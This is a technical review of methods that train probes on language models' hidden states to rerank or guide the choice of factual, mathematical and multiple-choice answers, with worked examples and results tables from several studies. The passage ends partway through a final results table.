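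The probe has thousands of weights but trains on only a few thousand answers, so it can fit chance patterns in the training data. Designers therefore penalise large weights. Orgad and colleagues penalised the sum of squared weights. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty on the sum of absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero.

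A pairwise loss trains the scorer on comparisons instead. For a correct answer a and a wrong answer b to the same question, it is

L = −log σ(z_a − z_b) = log(1 + e^(−(z_a − z_b)))

The loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69 when the two answers have the same z, and it approaches zero as the correct answer's z rises above the other's. In the Canberra example, the difference in z is about 2.23 and the loss is about 0.10. Yudin trained linear probes with this type of loss, called RankNet.

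The pairwise loss depends on z_a − z_b, which in a linear probe equals w · (h_a − h_b), so the constant and any part of the hidden state that both candidates share cancel out. Information about the question's difficulty therefore cannot reduce the pairwise loss, but it can reduce the cross-entropy loss because answers to easy questions are more often correct.

Slightly changing the scores in the earlier example of an easy and a hard question shows how the losses can conflict. Question A now has nine correct answers at 0.90 and one wrong answer at 0.95, and question B has nine wrong answers at 0.15 and one correct answer at 0.10. The AUC is again 0.81, although the scorer ranks the wrong answer above the correct one in all 18 pairs within a question.

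A second invented scorer has the opposite pattern. It gives A's correct answers 0.40 and the wrong one 0.30, and B's correct answer 0.70 and the wrong ones 0.60.

| | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| AUC over both questions | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Pairwise loss | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| Correct choices | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The first scorer has the better AUC and cross-entropy, but its choices are always wrong. The pairwise loss, averaged here over the pairs within each question, is lower for the second scorer, which chooses better. Real scorers are unlikely to differ this much, but Yudin found that a classifier could have a higher AUC than a pairwise probe and still choose worse answers.

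Pairwise training does not determine the constant b, because b cancels out of the loss, so a score of 0.7 no longer means anything on its own. The scores can be used to pick the best candidate, but not to tell whether all the candidates are probably wrong. The combined rule from the first section also has to change, because log s depends on b. Replacing log s with z gives log p + λz, where adding the same constant to every candidate's z does not change their order.

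### Training on questions that the model can answer

Another way to stop a probe from learning which questions are easy is to balance the training data. Gekhman and colleagues used the ordinary cross-entropy loss but trained on one correct and one wrong answer to each question. A probe that used only the question would be right half the time, so information about the question's difficulty would not help.

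Gekhman and colleagues train the probe on questions that the model answers correctly, a method they call knowledge-aware probing. If they simply marked all of the model's answers, most of the correct ones would come from questions to which the model knows the answer, and most of the wrong ones from questions to which it does not. The probe could then separate them by detecting whether the model knows the answer at all. When the model does know, its hidden states should contain information about both the correct answer and the wrong one, and the probe can learn to tell them apart. The researchers treat a correct greedy answer as a sign of knowledge, although it could sometimes be a lucky guess.

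They did not test whether this choice improves the scorer, and there is reason to doubt that it does. The scorer is most needed when greedy decoding fails, but it was trained only on questions where greedy decoding succeeded. The hidden states for a true answer ranked fourth may differ from those for one ranked first.

Another problem is that the correct example is always the greedy answer, while the wrong one is a random draw at high temperature. The correct answer will usually be more probable, so the probe could learn to recognise probability instead of truth. Gekhman and colleagues raise this objection against earlier studies that used made-up wrong answers, and they drew their own wrong answers from the model to reduce the problem. Their results show that the probe also learned something other than probability, since it ranked answers better than probability did and put "Volvo" above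 "BMW". A direct test would train two probes on the same number of answers, one with this selection of questions and one without it, and compare their choices on questions that greedy decoding gets wrong.

### Linear probes and larger scorers

Scorers range in size from a few thousand to hundreds of millions of parameters. The counts below for the probes and the small network are calculated from their published designs, using hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

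| Scorer | What it reads | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | one token at one layer | 4,097 |
| Yudin's pairwise probe | summaries of eight layers | about 6,100 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | one token at one layer | about 1.1 million |
| *TrajSelector* | hidden states of each reasoning step | about 600 million |

Azaria and Mitchell's network passes the hidden state through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it can learn combinations that a weighted sum cannot express. To test whether it was only memorising, they trained it on randomly shuffled true and false labels. It reached 62.5% accuracy on this training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. The network was therefore learning a pattern in the real data, but its accuracy fell to 71% on new topics, which shows that part of this pattern was specific to the training topics.

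More flexible scorers have not always helped much. Han and colleagues found that XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, was only marginally better than a logistic probe at detecting false claims in long texts. Combining the hidden states of five layers was not significantly better than using a single layer. However, these tests measured how well the scorers judged separate claims, and a small improvement in AUC could come with a larger change in which candidate is chosen.

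Yudin's probe uses hidden states from the whole answer, at eight evenly spaced layers. For each layer, it takes the mean and standard deviation of the hidden states over the generated tokens, along with the state at the final token. It then compresses each vector to 256 numbers, which gives 8 × 3 × 256 = 6,144 inputs. Averaging removes the need to locate the exact answer token, but it can dilute the signal if most of a long response is not about the answer. Yudin found that information about factual recall was spread across the layers, while information about mathematical reasoning was concentrated in the last third. Using several layers also makes the scorer less dependent on choosing the single best one.

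Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) argue in *Truth as a Trajectory* that linear probes on a single layer pick up surface wording, so they model how the hidden states change as the language model processes the text. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses a larger scorer, itself a small language model, which scores each step of a reasoning text and then combines the scores. Such a scorer may suit long solutions to mathematical problems, but a short answer such as "Canberra." has no steps to score.

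A linear probe is a sensible starting point for short factual answers. It needs few labeled answers and trains quickly enough that a designer can compare every layer. A good result is also easier to interpret than one from a large scorer, which might learn facts from its training data that the language model's hidden states do not contain.

### Testing on new questions

All answers to a question should go into the same split (training, development or test). Otherwise the scorer could learn from one wording of the correct answer in training and recognise another in the test. Azaria and Mitchell set a harder test by holding out whole topics. Probes often lose much of their accuracy on new kinds of task, so a result on held-out questions of the same kind doesn't show that the scorer will work on other kinds.

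The layer, the token, the penalty and the value of λ are chosen using the development questions. The measure that matters in use is the share of questions for which the scorer chooses a correct candidate, but it is noisy on small sets. With about 200 development questions, as in Gekhman and colleagues' study, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Neighbouring layers may differ by less than that, and the best-scoring of 32 layers will look better than it is. Counting correctly ranked pairs of candidates within each question gives a less noisy measure, and a separate test set shows how much of the apparent advantage was luck.

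### Matching hidden states to beams

The method requires access to the model's hidden states, so it can't be used with most commercial services, which return only text. To get around this when detecting false claims, Han and colleagues passed GPT-4o mini's text through an open Llama model and trained the probe on Llama's hidden states. The AUC was 0.65 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.71 with the 405-billion one, compared with 0.74 and 0.76 when each Llama model processed its own text. A scorer trained this way relies on what Llama encodes about a claim and can't use information encoded only in GPT-4o mini.

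With an open model, beam search makes it harder to track which hidden states belong to which answer. Software libraries store the states in a table with one row for each beam. MindNLP, a library for running language models, documents a separate set of rows for every generated token and every layer. The same row can belong to different answers from one step to the next.

Suppose a search of width 2 has "The" in row 1 and "Canberra" in row 2. At the next step, the two most probable partial answers are "Canberra is" and "Canberra,", which both extend row 2 and now occupy rows 1 and 2. The hidden state for "Canberra" is still in row 2 of the earlier table, but the one for "is" will be in row 1 of the next. A program that always reads row 1 would combine the states for "The" and "is" without raising an error, and the scorer would score an answer that no beam contains.

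To prevent this, libraries can return a record of which earlier row each beam came from, usually called beam_indices. Following this record backwards from a finished answer recovers the correct states. In the beam-search code of LM-Polygraph, a toolkit for estimating a model's uncertainty, users who request the hidden states get this record only if they also request the token scores.

It is also easy to pick the wrong hidden state for the end of the answer. A model computes a token's hidden state when it processes that token as input, and the search stops before the model processes the final token. The saved output therefore lacks the final token's state, and its last state belongs to the token before it.

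A second pass avoids both problems. The program places each finished candidate after the question and runs the whole text through the model once, so every token gets a hidden state in the right order. Gekhman and colleagues scored answers this way, including those they had added by hand. They reproduced the special tokens that would surround a real answer, because a different format could change the hidden states.

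The second pass takes extra time, but less than generating the answer did, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel instead of producing them one by one. The probe does only about 4,000 multiplications per candidate, compared with roughly 7 billion per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Most of the computation goes into generating the candidates, since a beam of width 10 requires about ten times as much computation per step as greedy decoding.

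Memory becomes a problem mainly during training. With 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per hidden state and two bytes per number, the states for one token take up about 0.26 megabytes. Ten beams of 20 tokens need about 52 megabytes, which is manageable. Saving the states for a single token from each of 1,000 answers to each of 1,700 questions would take about 450 gigabytes for all layers, but only about 14 gigabytes for one layer. Choosing the layer on a small sample first and saving only that layer for the rest therefore requires much less storage.

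The scorer will probably need retraining whenever the language model is updated. Its weights apply to particular positions in one layer's hidden states, and further training of the language model can change what those positions encode. The designer needs to collect hidden states from the updated model and check the scorer's choices again. The marked answers can be reused if the updated model still produces similar ones.

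## Does choosing by the scorer give more correct answers?

Choosing answers with a trained scorer usually gives a few more correct answers than greedy decoding, but the evidence for current models comes from candidates sampled at random, not from beam search. No published study appears to have used hidden states to rerank a modern language model's finished beams on factual questions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) combines probe signals with a beam search of width 5, but it scores partial answers during the search.

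The closest match, *Enhancing Fact Retrieval in PLMs through Truthfulness* (Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), uses versions of BERT and T5, older and much smaller models that can fill in a blank in a sentence. The researchers took the model's k most probable fillers, put each one into the sentence, and ran the result through the model again. They used a logistic regression on the final token's hidden state to label each completed sentence true or false, then returned the first filler on the list labelled true. They tested BERT only on one-token answers, so its list is much like what a beam of width k would return.

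The table gives accuracy on LAMA, a set of factual fill-in questions. The last two columns differ in whether the common answers in the training data were also common in the test data.

| Model | Most probable answer | Scorer, similar training answers | Scorer, unrelated training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.3% | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| BERT-large | 31.4% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| T5-base | 14.5% | 16.6% | 16.2% |
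| T5-large | 17.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% |

For the two BERT models, almost half the gain disappeared with the unrelated training answers, so the scorer had probably learned in part which answers are common. On a second test set with evenly spread answers, using the scorer gained about 2 points for BERT and almost nothing for T5. The researchers also reported each result at the best value of k, between 10 and 100, which overstates the gain if they picked k on the test questions.

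### Earlier reranking of summaries and translations

Researchers have reranked finished beams before, using signals from outside the model. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tried to reduce factual errors in summaries of news articles. They used an entailment model, a separate model that estimates the probability N(d, s) that sentence s follows from sentence d. The score of a summary with n sentences was

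score = (1/n) Σ max N(d, s)

where the maximum runs over the sentences d of the article and the sum over the sentences s of the summary. One supporting sentence in the article is enough for each claim, but every claim needs support.

For each of 200 articles, crowdworkers checked five summaries taken from a beam of width 100. The five included both correct and incorrect summaries for 107 articles. On those articles, beam search's top-ranked summary was wrong 42.1% of the time. Reranking with a version of BERT, the best of five entailment models, lowered this to 28.0%. It replaced 25 incorrect choices with correct ones, but also replaced 10 correct choices with incorrect ones. Two of the other models raised the error rate.

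The gain did not carry over to the final test. Falke and colleagues did not have the BERT model available when they ran it, so they used a weaker one, which had lowered the error rate to 39.3% in the first experiment. They reranked all 100 beams for each of 100 new articles, and errors rose from 26% to 29%. A difference of three articles could easily be due to chance, though the larger pool may also have hurt the results. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) later confirmed that finished beams contain summaries more faithful than the top-ranked one, so a lack of better candidates was not the obstacle.

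In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) used ALTI+, a measure computed from inside the translation model. It estimates how much each generated token depends on the source sentence rather than on the translation so far, and it needs no training on labelled errors. If a hotel guest described the view and the translation praises the staff, the translation should get a low score. Their system flagged suspicious translations, generated alternatives, and used ALTI+ to pick one.

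ALTI+ chose translations about as well as COMET-QE, a separate model trained to judge translation quality. But it was much better at detecting hallucinations, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.70, so again a better detector was not necessarily a better selector. ALTI+ is also unlikely to help with factual questions. It gave translations with less severe errors, which still follow the source, about the same scores as correct ones. A wrong answer can likewise respond directly to the question, as "Sydney." does to a question about Australia's capital.

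### Thirty samples per question

Orgad and colleagues tested selection by a probe on TriviaQA, on Math, which consists of short arithmetic word problems, and on Winobias, where the task is to identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences that invite a gender stereotype. They sampled 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and chose the one their probe scored highest. The probe read the last token of the exact answer. They compared this choice with the greedy answer, a random sample, and the most frequent answer (majority vote).

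| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7b | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| | Llama-3-8b | 66% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| | Mistral-7b-Instruct | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| | Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Math | Mistral-7b | 25% | 36% | 49% | 60% |
| | Llama-3-8b | 30% | 47% | 62% | 70% |
| | Mistral-7b-Instruct | 55% | 52% | 57% | 70% |
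| | Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 89% | 87% | 91% | 91% |
| Winobias | Mistral-7b | 69% | 58% | 62% | 83% |
| | Llama-3-8b | 73% | 61% | 66% | 84% |
| | Mistral-7b-Instruct | 77% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| | Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 75% | 74% | 76% | 83% |

On TriviaQA, the probe beat greedy decoding by about 3 points on average, close to the rise from 21.2% to 23.7% that Gekhman and colleagues measured. It beat the majority vote by less than 1 point on average. For Mistral without instruction tuning, it did worse than both greedy decoding and the majority vote.

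The quality of the pool explains much of this variation. In all four models, the probe beat a random choice from the same pool by 6 to 10 points. But for the two models without instruction tuning, a random sample was 8 or 9 points less accurate than the greedy answer, so most of the probe's gain only made up that difference. For the instruction-tuned models, random samples were about as accurate as the greedy answer, so most of the probe's gain was also a gain over the greedy answer. A beam would leave out many of the improbable answers that weakened the first two pools, but the wrong answers left in it would be ones the model considers highly probable.

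The larger gains on Math and Winobias should be interpreted with some caution. On Math, greedy decoding scored below a random sample in the two models without instruction tuning. A majority vote raised Llama-3-8b from 30% to 62% without using any hidden states, and the probe added another 8 points. On Winobias, the probe beat the majority vote by 18 to 21 points in the same two models. Each probe was trained on marked answers to the same benchmark, so part of its advantage may come from ordinary training on the task, which greedy decoding and voting did not get.

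### Which errors the probe corrects

Orgad and colleagues also sorted the TriviaQA questions by the pattern of each question's 30 answers. Their categories cover 96% of Mistral-7b-Instruct's errors, and some questions fit more than one category. The table shows the model's accuracy in each category where the choice of answer could matter.

| Pattern in the 30 answers | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
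|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half correct, with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| One wrong answer at least half the time, correct answer at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| A correct and a wrong answer, each at least 5 times and within 5 of each other | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| More than 10 different answers, correct answer at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| Refusal at least half the time | 6% | 6% | 0% | 28% |

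When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe chose the correct answer, "Blaenavon". When asked which letter appears in no US state's name, the model split evenly between Q, the correct answer, and X. When asked who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, it produced more than 20 names, and the real author, Frederick Forsyth, appeared once.

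On questions like these, the probe beat greedy decoding by 33 to 46 points, but it gained only 1 point when the model was mostly right. According to the paper's main text, one of the larger gains came from questions with many answers and no correct one, but no selector could succeed on those. The appendix shows that the gain came from questions with at least one correct sample.

The difference comes largely from how much room there is to improve. When the model is mostly right, the greedy answer is correct 88% of the time and a majority vote is correct almost by definition, so the probe can't do better than the vote. When one wrong answer dominates, the vote fails by definition and the greedy answer is usually the same mistake, so any correct choice by the probe is a gain. The probe's results on these questions still reflect a real signal, since it was right on 53% of them and a random choice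 was right on 15%.

Sorting questions this way requires the answer key. A pool with 25 copies of one answer and 5 of another looks the same whether the common answer is right or wrong, but the probe should overrule the majority only when it is wrong. With Mistral without instruction tuning, the probe overruled correct majorities often enough to lower accuracy from 98% to 91% on questions where most candidates were correct. It raised accuracy from 3% to 27% where one wrong answer dominated, but by only 6 points on evenly split questions and not at all on those with many different answers.

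A system could avoid this loss by using the probe only on the kinds of question where it helps. Orgad and colleagues trained other probes to predict a question's category from the hidden states of the greedy answer. On TriviaQA, these probes were good at detecting questions with many different answers, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. The categories with the largest gains were the hardest to detect, with an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions with a dominant wrong answer and 0.61 to 0.68 for evenly split ones.

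Orgad and colleagues present the selection experiment as a diagnostic tool, not a remedy for errors. But an appendix lists resampling and using the probe to choose an answer as one option for developers dealing with consistent errors.

### Four samples per question

Yudin tested a smaller pool in 2026, drawing four answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperature 0.3. On TriviaQA, the pairwise probe reached 56.4% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for majority voting, averaged over three runs. When at least one of the four answers was correct, the probe chose a correct one 91.2% of the time.

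Majority voting also does well on the questions that had a correct candidate, so that last figure is less impressive than it sounds. The probe closed 58.4% of the gap between majority voting and the oracle, which implies an oracle accuracy of about 60%. Dividing 56.4% by 91.2% gives a similar estimate of about 62%. Majority voting must then have been right on roughly 83% to 86% of the questions that had a correct candidate. The four answers probably often agreed at such a low temperature, and when all four are correct, any method will choose a correct answer.

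On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the probe beat majority voting by 2.1 points with two answers per question. With four answers, the difference shrank to 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and was no longer statistically significant. One likely reason is that a vote between two different answers is always a tie, whereas four answers can produce a majority. The probe's advantage with two answers may therefore be due as much to the weakness of voting as to the quality of the probe.

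The labels used in training also matter. *ARBITER* (2026) linked each of 24 sampled answers to those with the most similar hidden states, without training a classifier on correctness. In its example, the two largest groups of answers became distinguishable but still partly overlapped, and the paper concludes that similarity alone varies too gradually to pick the correct answer. Even a trained probe may succeed by relying on simpler cues. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a selector that saw only surface features such as length chose correctly on 35 of 39 questions, compared with 34 for the probe.

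### Choosing among given options

The largest reported gains come from multiple-choice questions, where the benchmark supplies the candidates. Ho, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *NoVo*, used the attention heads, the parts of each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Each head produces a vector at the last token of the text. NoVo keeps only the vector's length, or norm:

T = √(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₘ²)

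where c₁ to cₘ are the numbers in the vector.

To find useful heads, the researchers ran 30 questions with known answers through the model. For each head, they counted how often the correct option had the largest norm and how often it had the smallest. They chose the more accurate of these two rules for each head, then kept roughly the top 15% of heads by accuracy. On a new question, the model processes each option separately after the question, each remaining head votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. The procedure needs labelled questions but doesn't adjust any weights.

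Using 30 questions from a separate benchmark of easy science questions, NoVo raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on TruthfulQA's MC1 from 53.9% to 78.1%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 34.3% to 70.1%. The method was less reliable on other benchmarks. Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 63.4% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, and Llama-2-7B lost 5 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

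Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared a linear probe's predictions with the model's own choices. Unlike a reranking scorer, their probe reads one hidden state, after the model has seen the question and all the options, and predicts which option is correct. The table gives the model's accuracy and the probe's gain over it, in percentage points, on some of their benchmarks.

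| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe's gain | Llama-3.1-8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ, questions about age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8k, arithmetic | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 90.9% | +0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

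The gains were large on TruthfulQA and on BBQ, which tests social bias, but close to zero on most tests of knowledge. On those tests, a linear probe found little information in the hidden states that the model wasn't already using to choose its answer. A 20-point gain on TruthfulQA is therefore poor evidence that a scorer would help as much on ordinary factual questions.

The large gains could also come from the probe learning patterns in the benchmarks. About half of BBQ's questions do not give enough information for an answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that the model overrides what it has encoded because it prefers to give a definite answer. But a probe trained on BBQ could also learn that "undetermined" is often correct there. Similarly, a probe trained on TruthfulQA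 could learn the surface cues that *Judging by the Cover* found.

A benchmark's answer options are an easier pool to choose from than generated answers, even without such cues. The correct answer is always among them, so coverage is 100%. Grading is also simple, because the benchmark marks one option as correct and no alternative wordings need checking. The false answers in a generated pool are the model's own mistakes, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same false options, which may not be the ones a particular model is most likely to produce.

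The scorer is also less likely to pick the correct answer when there are more different wrong ones. If it has a 90% chance of ranking the correct answer above any one wrong answer, and these comparisons are independent, it picks the correct answer over three wrong ones 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. With 29 different wrong answers, it does so only 0.9²⁹ ≈ 5% of the time. Real comparisons are not independent, and sampled pools contain repeated answers. The 29 copies of "Caerleon" were almost like a single wrong answer, so "Blaenavon" was easier to find than the size of the pool suggests. In a beam, each wrong answer is a different string, and the scorer has to rank the correct answer above all of them.

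## Can the scorer guide the search before the answers are finished?

A reranker can only choose among the answers the search has kept. A designer can instead use the scorer during the search, to decide which partial answers to keep. This could save a true answer that plain beam search would have dropped as too improbable, but it could also drop one that plain beam search would have kept.

### A beam search with a scorer inside it

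With a scorer, each round of a search of width k works as follows:

1. For each partial answer, list the m most probable next tokens. This gives k × m extensions.
2. Run the new token of each extension through the model and read its hidden state at the chosen layer.
3. Compute the score s from that hidden state and the total log p + λ log s, where p is the probability of the whole partial answer.
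4. Keep the k extensions with the highest totals and delete the rest.
5. Repeat until the answers are finished, then return the one with the highest total.

A token has no hidden state until the model has processed it, so this version must run all k × m extensions through the model at each step, whereas ordinary beam search runs only the k survivors. With a beam width of 5 and five candidate tokens per beam, the model processes 25 extensions per step instead of 5. Each step's log s should replace the previous one, because adding them up would count much of the same evidence repeatedly and penalise longer answers.

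The Canberra example shows what can go wrong. With λ = 1, the search ranks partial answers by p × s. Suppose that the scorer learned from finished answers and gives these scores after the first token:

| Partial answer | p | s | p × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

A guided search of width 2 keeps "Sydney" and "Melbourne" and permanently drops "Canberra". Plain beam search would have kept "Canberra", and reranking the finished answers would then have returned it, since "Canberra." scores 0.27 × 0.7 ≈ 0.19 and "Sydney." scores 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08.

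The risk of discarding the true answer grows with the number of rounds. If the true answer had a 95% chance of surviving each round, independently of the other rounds, it would survive ten rounds only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. A reranker could discard it only once, because it makes one decision per question.

### What the score of a partial answer has to predict

A finished answer is true or false, but many partial answers are neither. "Adam", from the earlier example, could lead to the right "Smith" or the wrong "Levine". A useful score for "Adam" has to forecast which ending the model will write. One natural target is the probability that the model will finish correctly:

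V(prefix) = Σ p(ending | prefix) × c(prefix + ending)

where the sum runs over all possible endings and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model follows "Adam" with "Smith" 30% of the time and with wrong names otherwise, V is 0.3.

A probe can learn to estimate V if its designer samples many answers, grades them, and labels every token with its answer's grade. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when, for each hidden state, the probe outputs the share of correct answers among those that pass through it. The estimate holds only if the model later finishes its answers the way it did in the probe's training data. V may also be too strict a criterion for a search that keeps several endings, because a prefix with a V of 0.1 is worth keeping if the scorer can identify the one good ending once the model has written it.

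The system can also reduce how much the scorer has to predict by writing part of the ending before scoring, or by waiting to score until the end of a claim.

### Scoring only where the text could diverge

Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2024) tried writing ahead in *HALLUCANA*. They used Falcon-7b-instruct, an open model now several generations old, to write short biographies, and trained two small neural networks on its hidden states.

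A prompt classifier reads the last token of the request before the model writes anything, and the system declines to answer if the score is too low. The researchers trained this classifier on how often the names in a question appeared together in the model's training text, so it detects familiar subjects rather than true statements. It predicted the accuracy of the biographies slightly better than a version trained on correct and incorrect answers.

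A branch classifier guides generation before the answer is finished, but only at steps where the next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning that several tokens have similar probabilities. In a sentence about where King Charles was born, many words could follow "born in the", but after "Buckingham" the word "Palace" is almost certain. At an uncertain step, the system takes the three most probable tokens and continues each greedily until the branch is eight tokens long or the sentence ends. The classifier scores each branch from its last hidden state. The system removes branches that score below a threshold, then chooses among the rest by combining the classifier's score with the model's own. If it removes all three, it writes a full stop. The system keeps only one branch at each decision, so the method extends greedy decoding rather than beam search.

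The table gives results for 500 people. A fact counts as supported if it agrees with a reference source. The last column measures computation.

| Method | Facts supported | Facts per biography | Requests answered | Tokens processed per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 25.4% | 15.2 | 100% | 7.8 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 29.9% | 11.7 | 94.2% | 53.4 |
| Prompt classifier only | 30.3% | 15.1 | 71.7% | 7.9 |
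| Branch classifier only | 30.9% | 14.0 | 75.4% | 51.6 |
| Both classifiers | 36.0% | 14.4 | 56.3% | 47.1 |

The paper's main claim is that quality improved by up to 2.5 times on the researchers' own index, which combines accuracy, length and the share of requests answered. Much of the gain in accuracy comes from refusals. The prompt classifier doesn't change the text, but it raises average accuracy by 4.9 points because the system no longer writes about people the model knows little about. Multiplying the averages gives rough counts per request of 3.9 supported and 11.3 unsupported facts for greedy decoding, and 2.9 and 5.2 for the full system. The full system therefore removes more than half of the unsupported facts and about a quarter of the supported ones.

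The paper also reports using six times less computation than SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that generates extra texts to check the first one. But the full system still needs about six times as much computation per fact as greedy decoding.

On a development set of 183 people, scoring every step instead of only the uncertain ones cut the share of requests answered from 48.6% to 16.4% and nearly tripled the computation per fact. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the classifier. Each extra decision is another chance to reject a good branch, as in the ten-round calculation.

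The evidence for writing ahead is weaker. When the classifier scored each branch after a single token, the system answered only 33.3% of requests, but 40.9% of the facts in those biographies were supported, compared with 33.7% for the full system. Writing eight tokens ahead mainly prevented refusals. The two versions scored almost the same on the researchers' index (1.44 and 1.52), and the one that didn't write ahead needed about a quarter as much computation.

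### Scoring partial solutions to arithmetic problems

*ThoughtProbe* (Wang and Xu, 2025) uses a logistic regression to guide the search for solutions to arithmetic word problems. In each of three rounds, it extends a partial solution in ten ways, each opening with a different token, and keeps the three extensions with the highest scores at their last token. The extensions are one token long in the first round and 20 tokens long in the other two. Greedy decoding then finishes the surviving solutions. The system adds up the final scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest sum. It uses the language model's probabilities to choose the ten opening tokens, but not for ranking.

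The training labels make the scores hard to interpret. Positive examples were correct solutions of more than 30 tokens, and negative examples were wrong ones of fewer than 30. Every token received the label of its whole solution, so the classifier was trained to forecast that label from a partial solution. But length alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier could have learned to forecast whether a solution would be long instead of whether it would be correct. On Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, long correct solutions still scored higher on average than long wrong ones, so length doesn't fully explain the scores.

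With Mistral-7b on GSM8K, the search reached 40.2% accuracy when summed scores decided the final answer. Greedy decoding reached 11.9%, or 26.2% with a prompt that told the model to think step by step. The search produced at least one correct answer for 85.4% of the problems, but more than half of these still ended in a wrong answer. A majority vote over the same candidates scored 39.2%, and choosing the single solution with the highest score gave 27.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the solutions that the search produced, and the scorer added little to the final choice.

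The classifier's quality did matter during the search, since the result fell from 40.2% to 13.8% when Wang and Xu used the layers on which it was least accurate. In tests with Phi-1.5 that kept the total length fixed, accuracy peaked at three or four rounds and then declined. Repeated pruning could explain the decline, but more rounds also meant shorter pieces, which are more likely to stop in the middle of a calculation. Wang and Xu list two limitations, the arbitrary cuts and the use of final outcomes to judge partial progress.

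### Waiting for the end of a reasoning step

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) scores whole reasoning steps, which avoids cutting the text at arbitrary points. The language model writes each step on its own line. The scorer is a transformer, like the language model, but has fewer than 10 million parameters. It reads the hidden states of every token in the step at every layer, averages its results over the tokens, and outputs the probability that the step is correct. The conference version appeared in July 2026 as *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*.

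To train the scorer, the researchers collected three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems. A language model that could see the reference answers then labeled each step as right or wrong. The labeler was DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, in one version and the model that had written the solutions in the other. Because each step has its own label, the scorer does not have to infer from how the solution ended whether a step is right.

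Ni and colleagues also tested which tokens most affected the score by replacing each token's hidden state, one at a time, with an average. The final token had the largest effect in about 40% of steps, and a full stop did in about 27%. A scorer applied to a half-written step would miss much of this information.

The PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the scorer finds wrong steps. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the scorer flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a step usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the area summarises performance across all thresholds. A perfect scorer gets 1, and random scoring gets roughly the share of steps that are wrong, which averaged 0.278 here, so these values are not comparable with ordinary AUCs.

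The project's page, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Probing Internal States of Large Language Models* (2026), gives 0.604 for ReProbe and 0.509 for a linear probe, but the two probes may have been trained on different labels. According to the paper, the comparison used DeepSeek-R1's labels, yet its main results give 0.582 for the ReProbe version trained on those labels and 0.604 for the version trained on the model's own labels. If so, ReProbe's advantage over the linear probe would be about 0.07 instead of 0.095. The linear probe also had to predict a label for each token, so the gap is not due only to the linear probe's simpler form.

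The main alternatives to ReProbe are process reward models, separate language models trained to score reasoning steps from the text alone. The best one scored 0.565 on the same steps. It did slightly better than ReProbe on mathematics, which both were trained on, and worse on planning and general questions. With Qwen3-32B, a larger model that reasons at length before answering, a reward model averaged 0.613, compared with 0.585 for ReProbe.

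The search keeps five partial solutions, samples five next steps for each, and retains the five highest-scoring of the resulting 25. The table compares this search with a single sampled solution from Qwen3-8B, averaged over the same seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single sample | Search with best reward model | Search with ReProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92.4% | 89.8% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K, arithmetic | 95.6% | 80.4% | 98.8% |
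| ProofNet, proofs | 74.1% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
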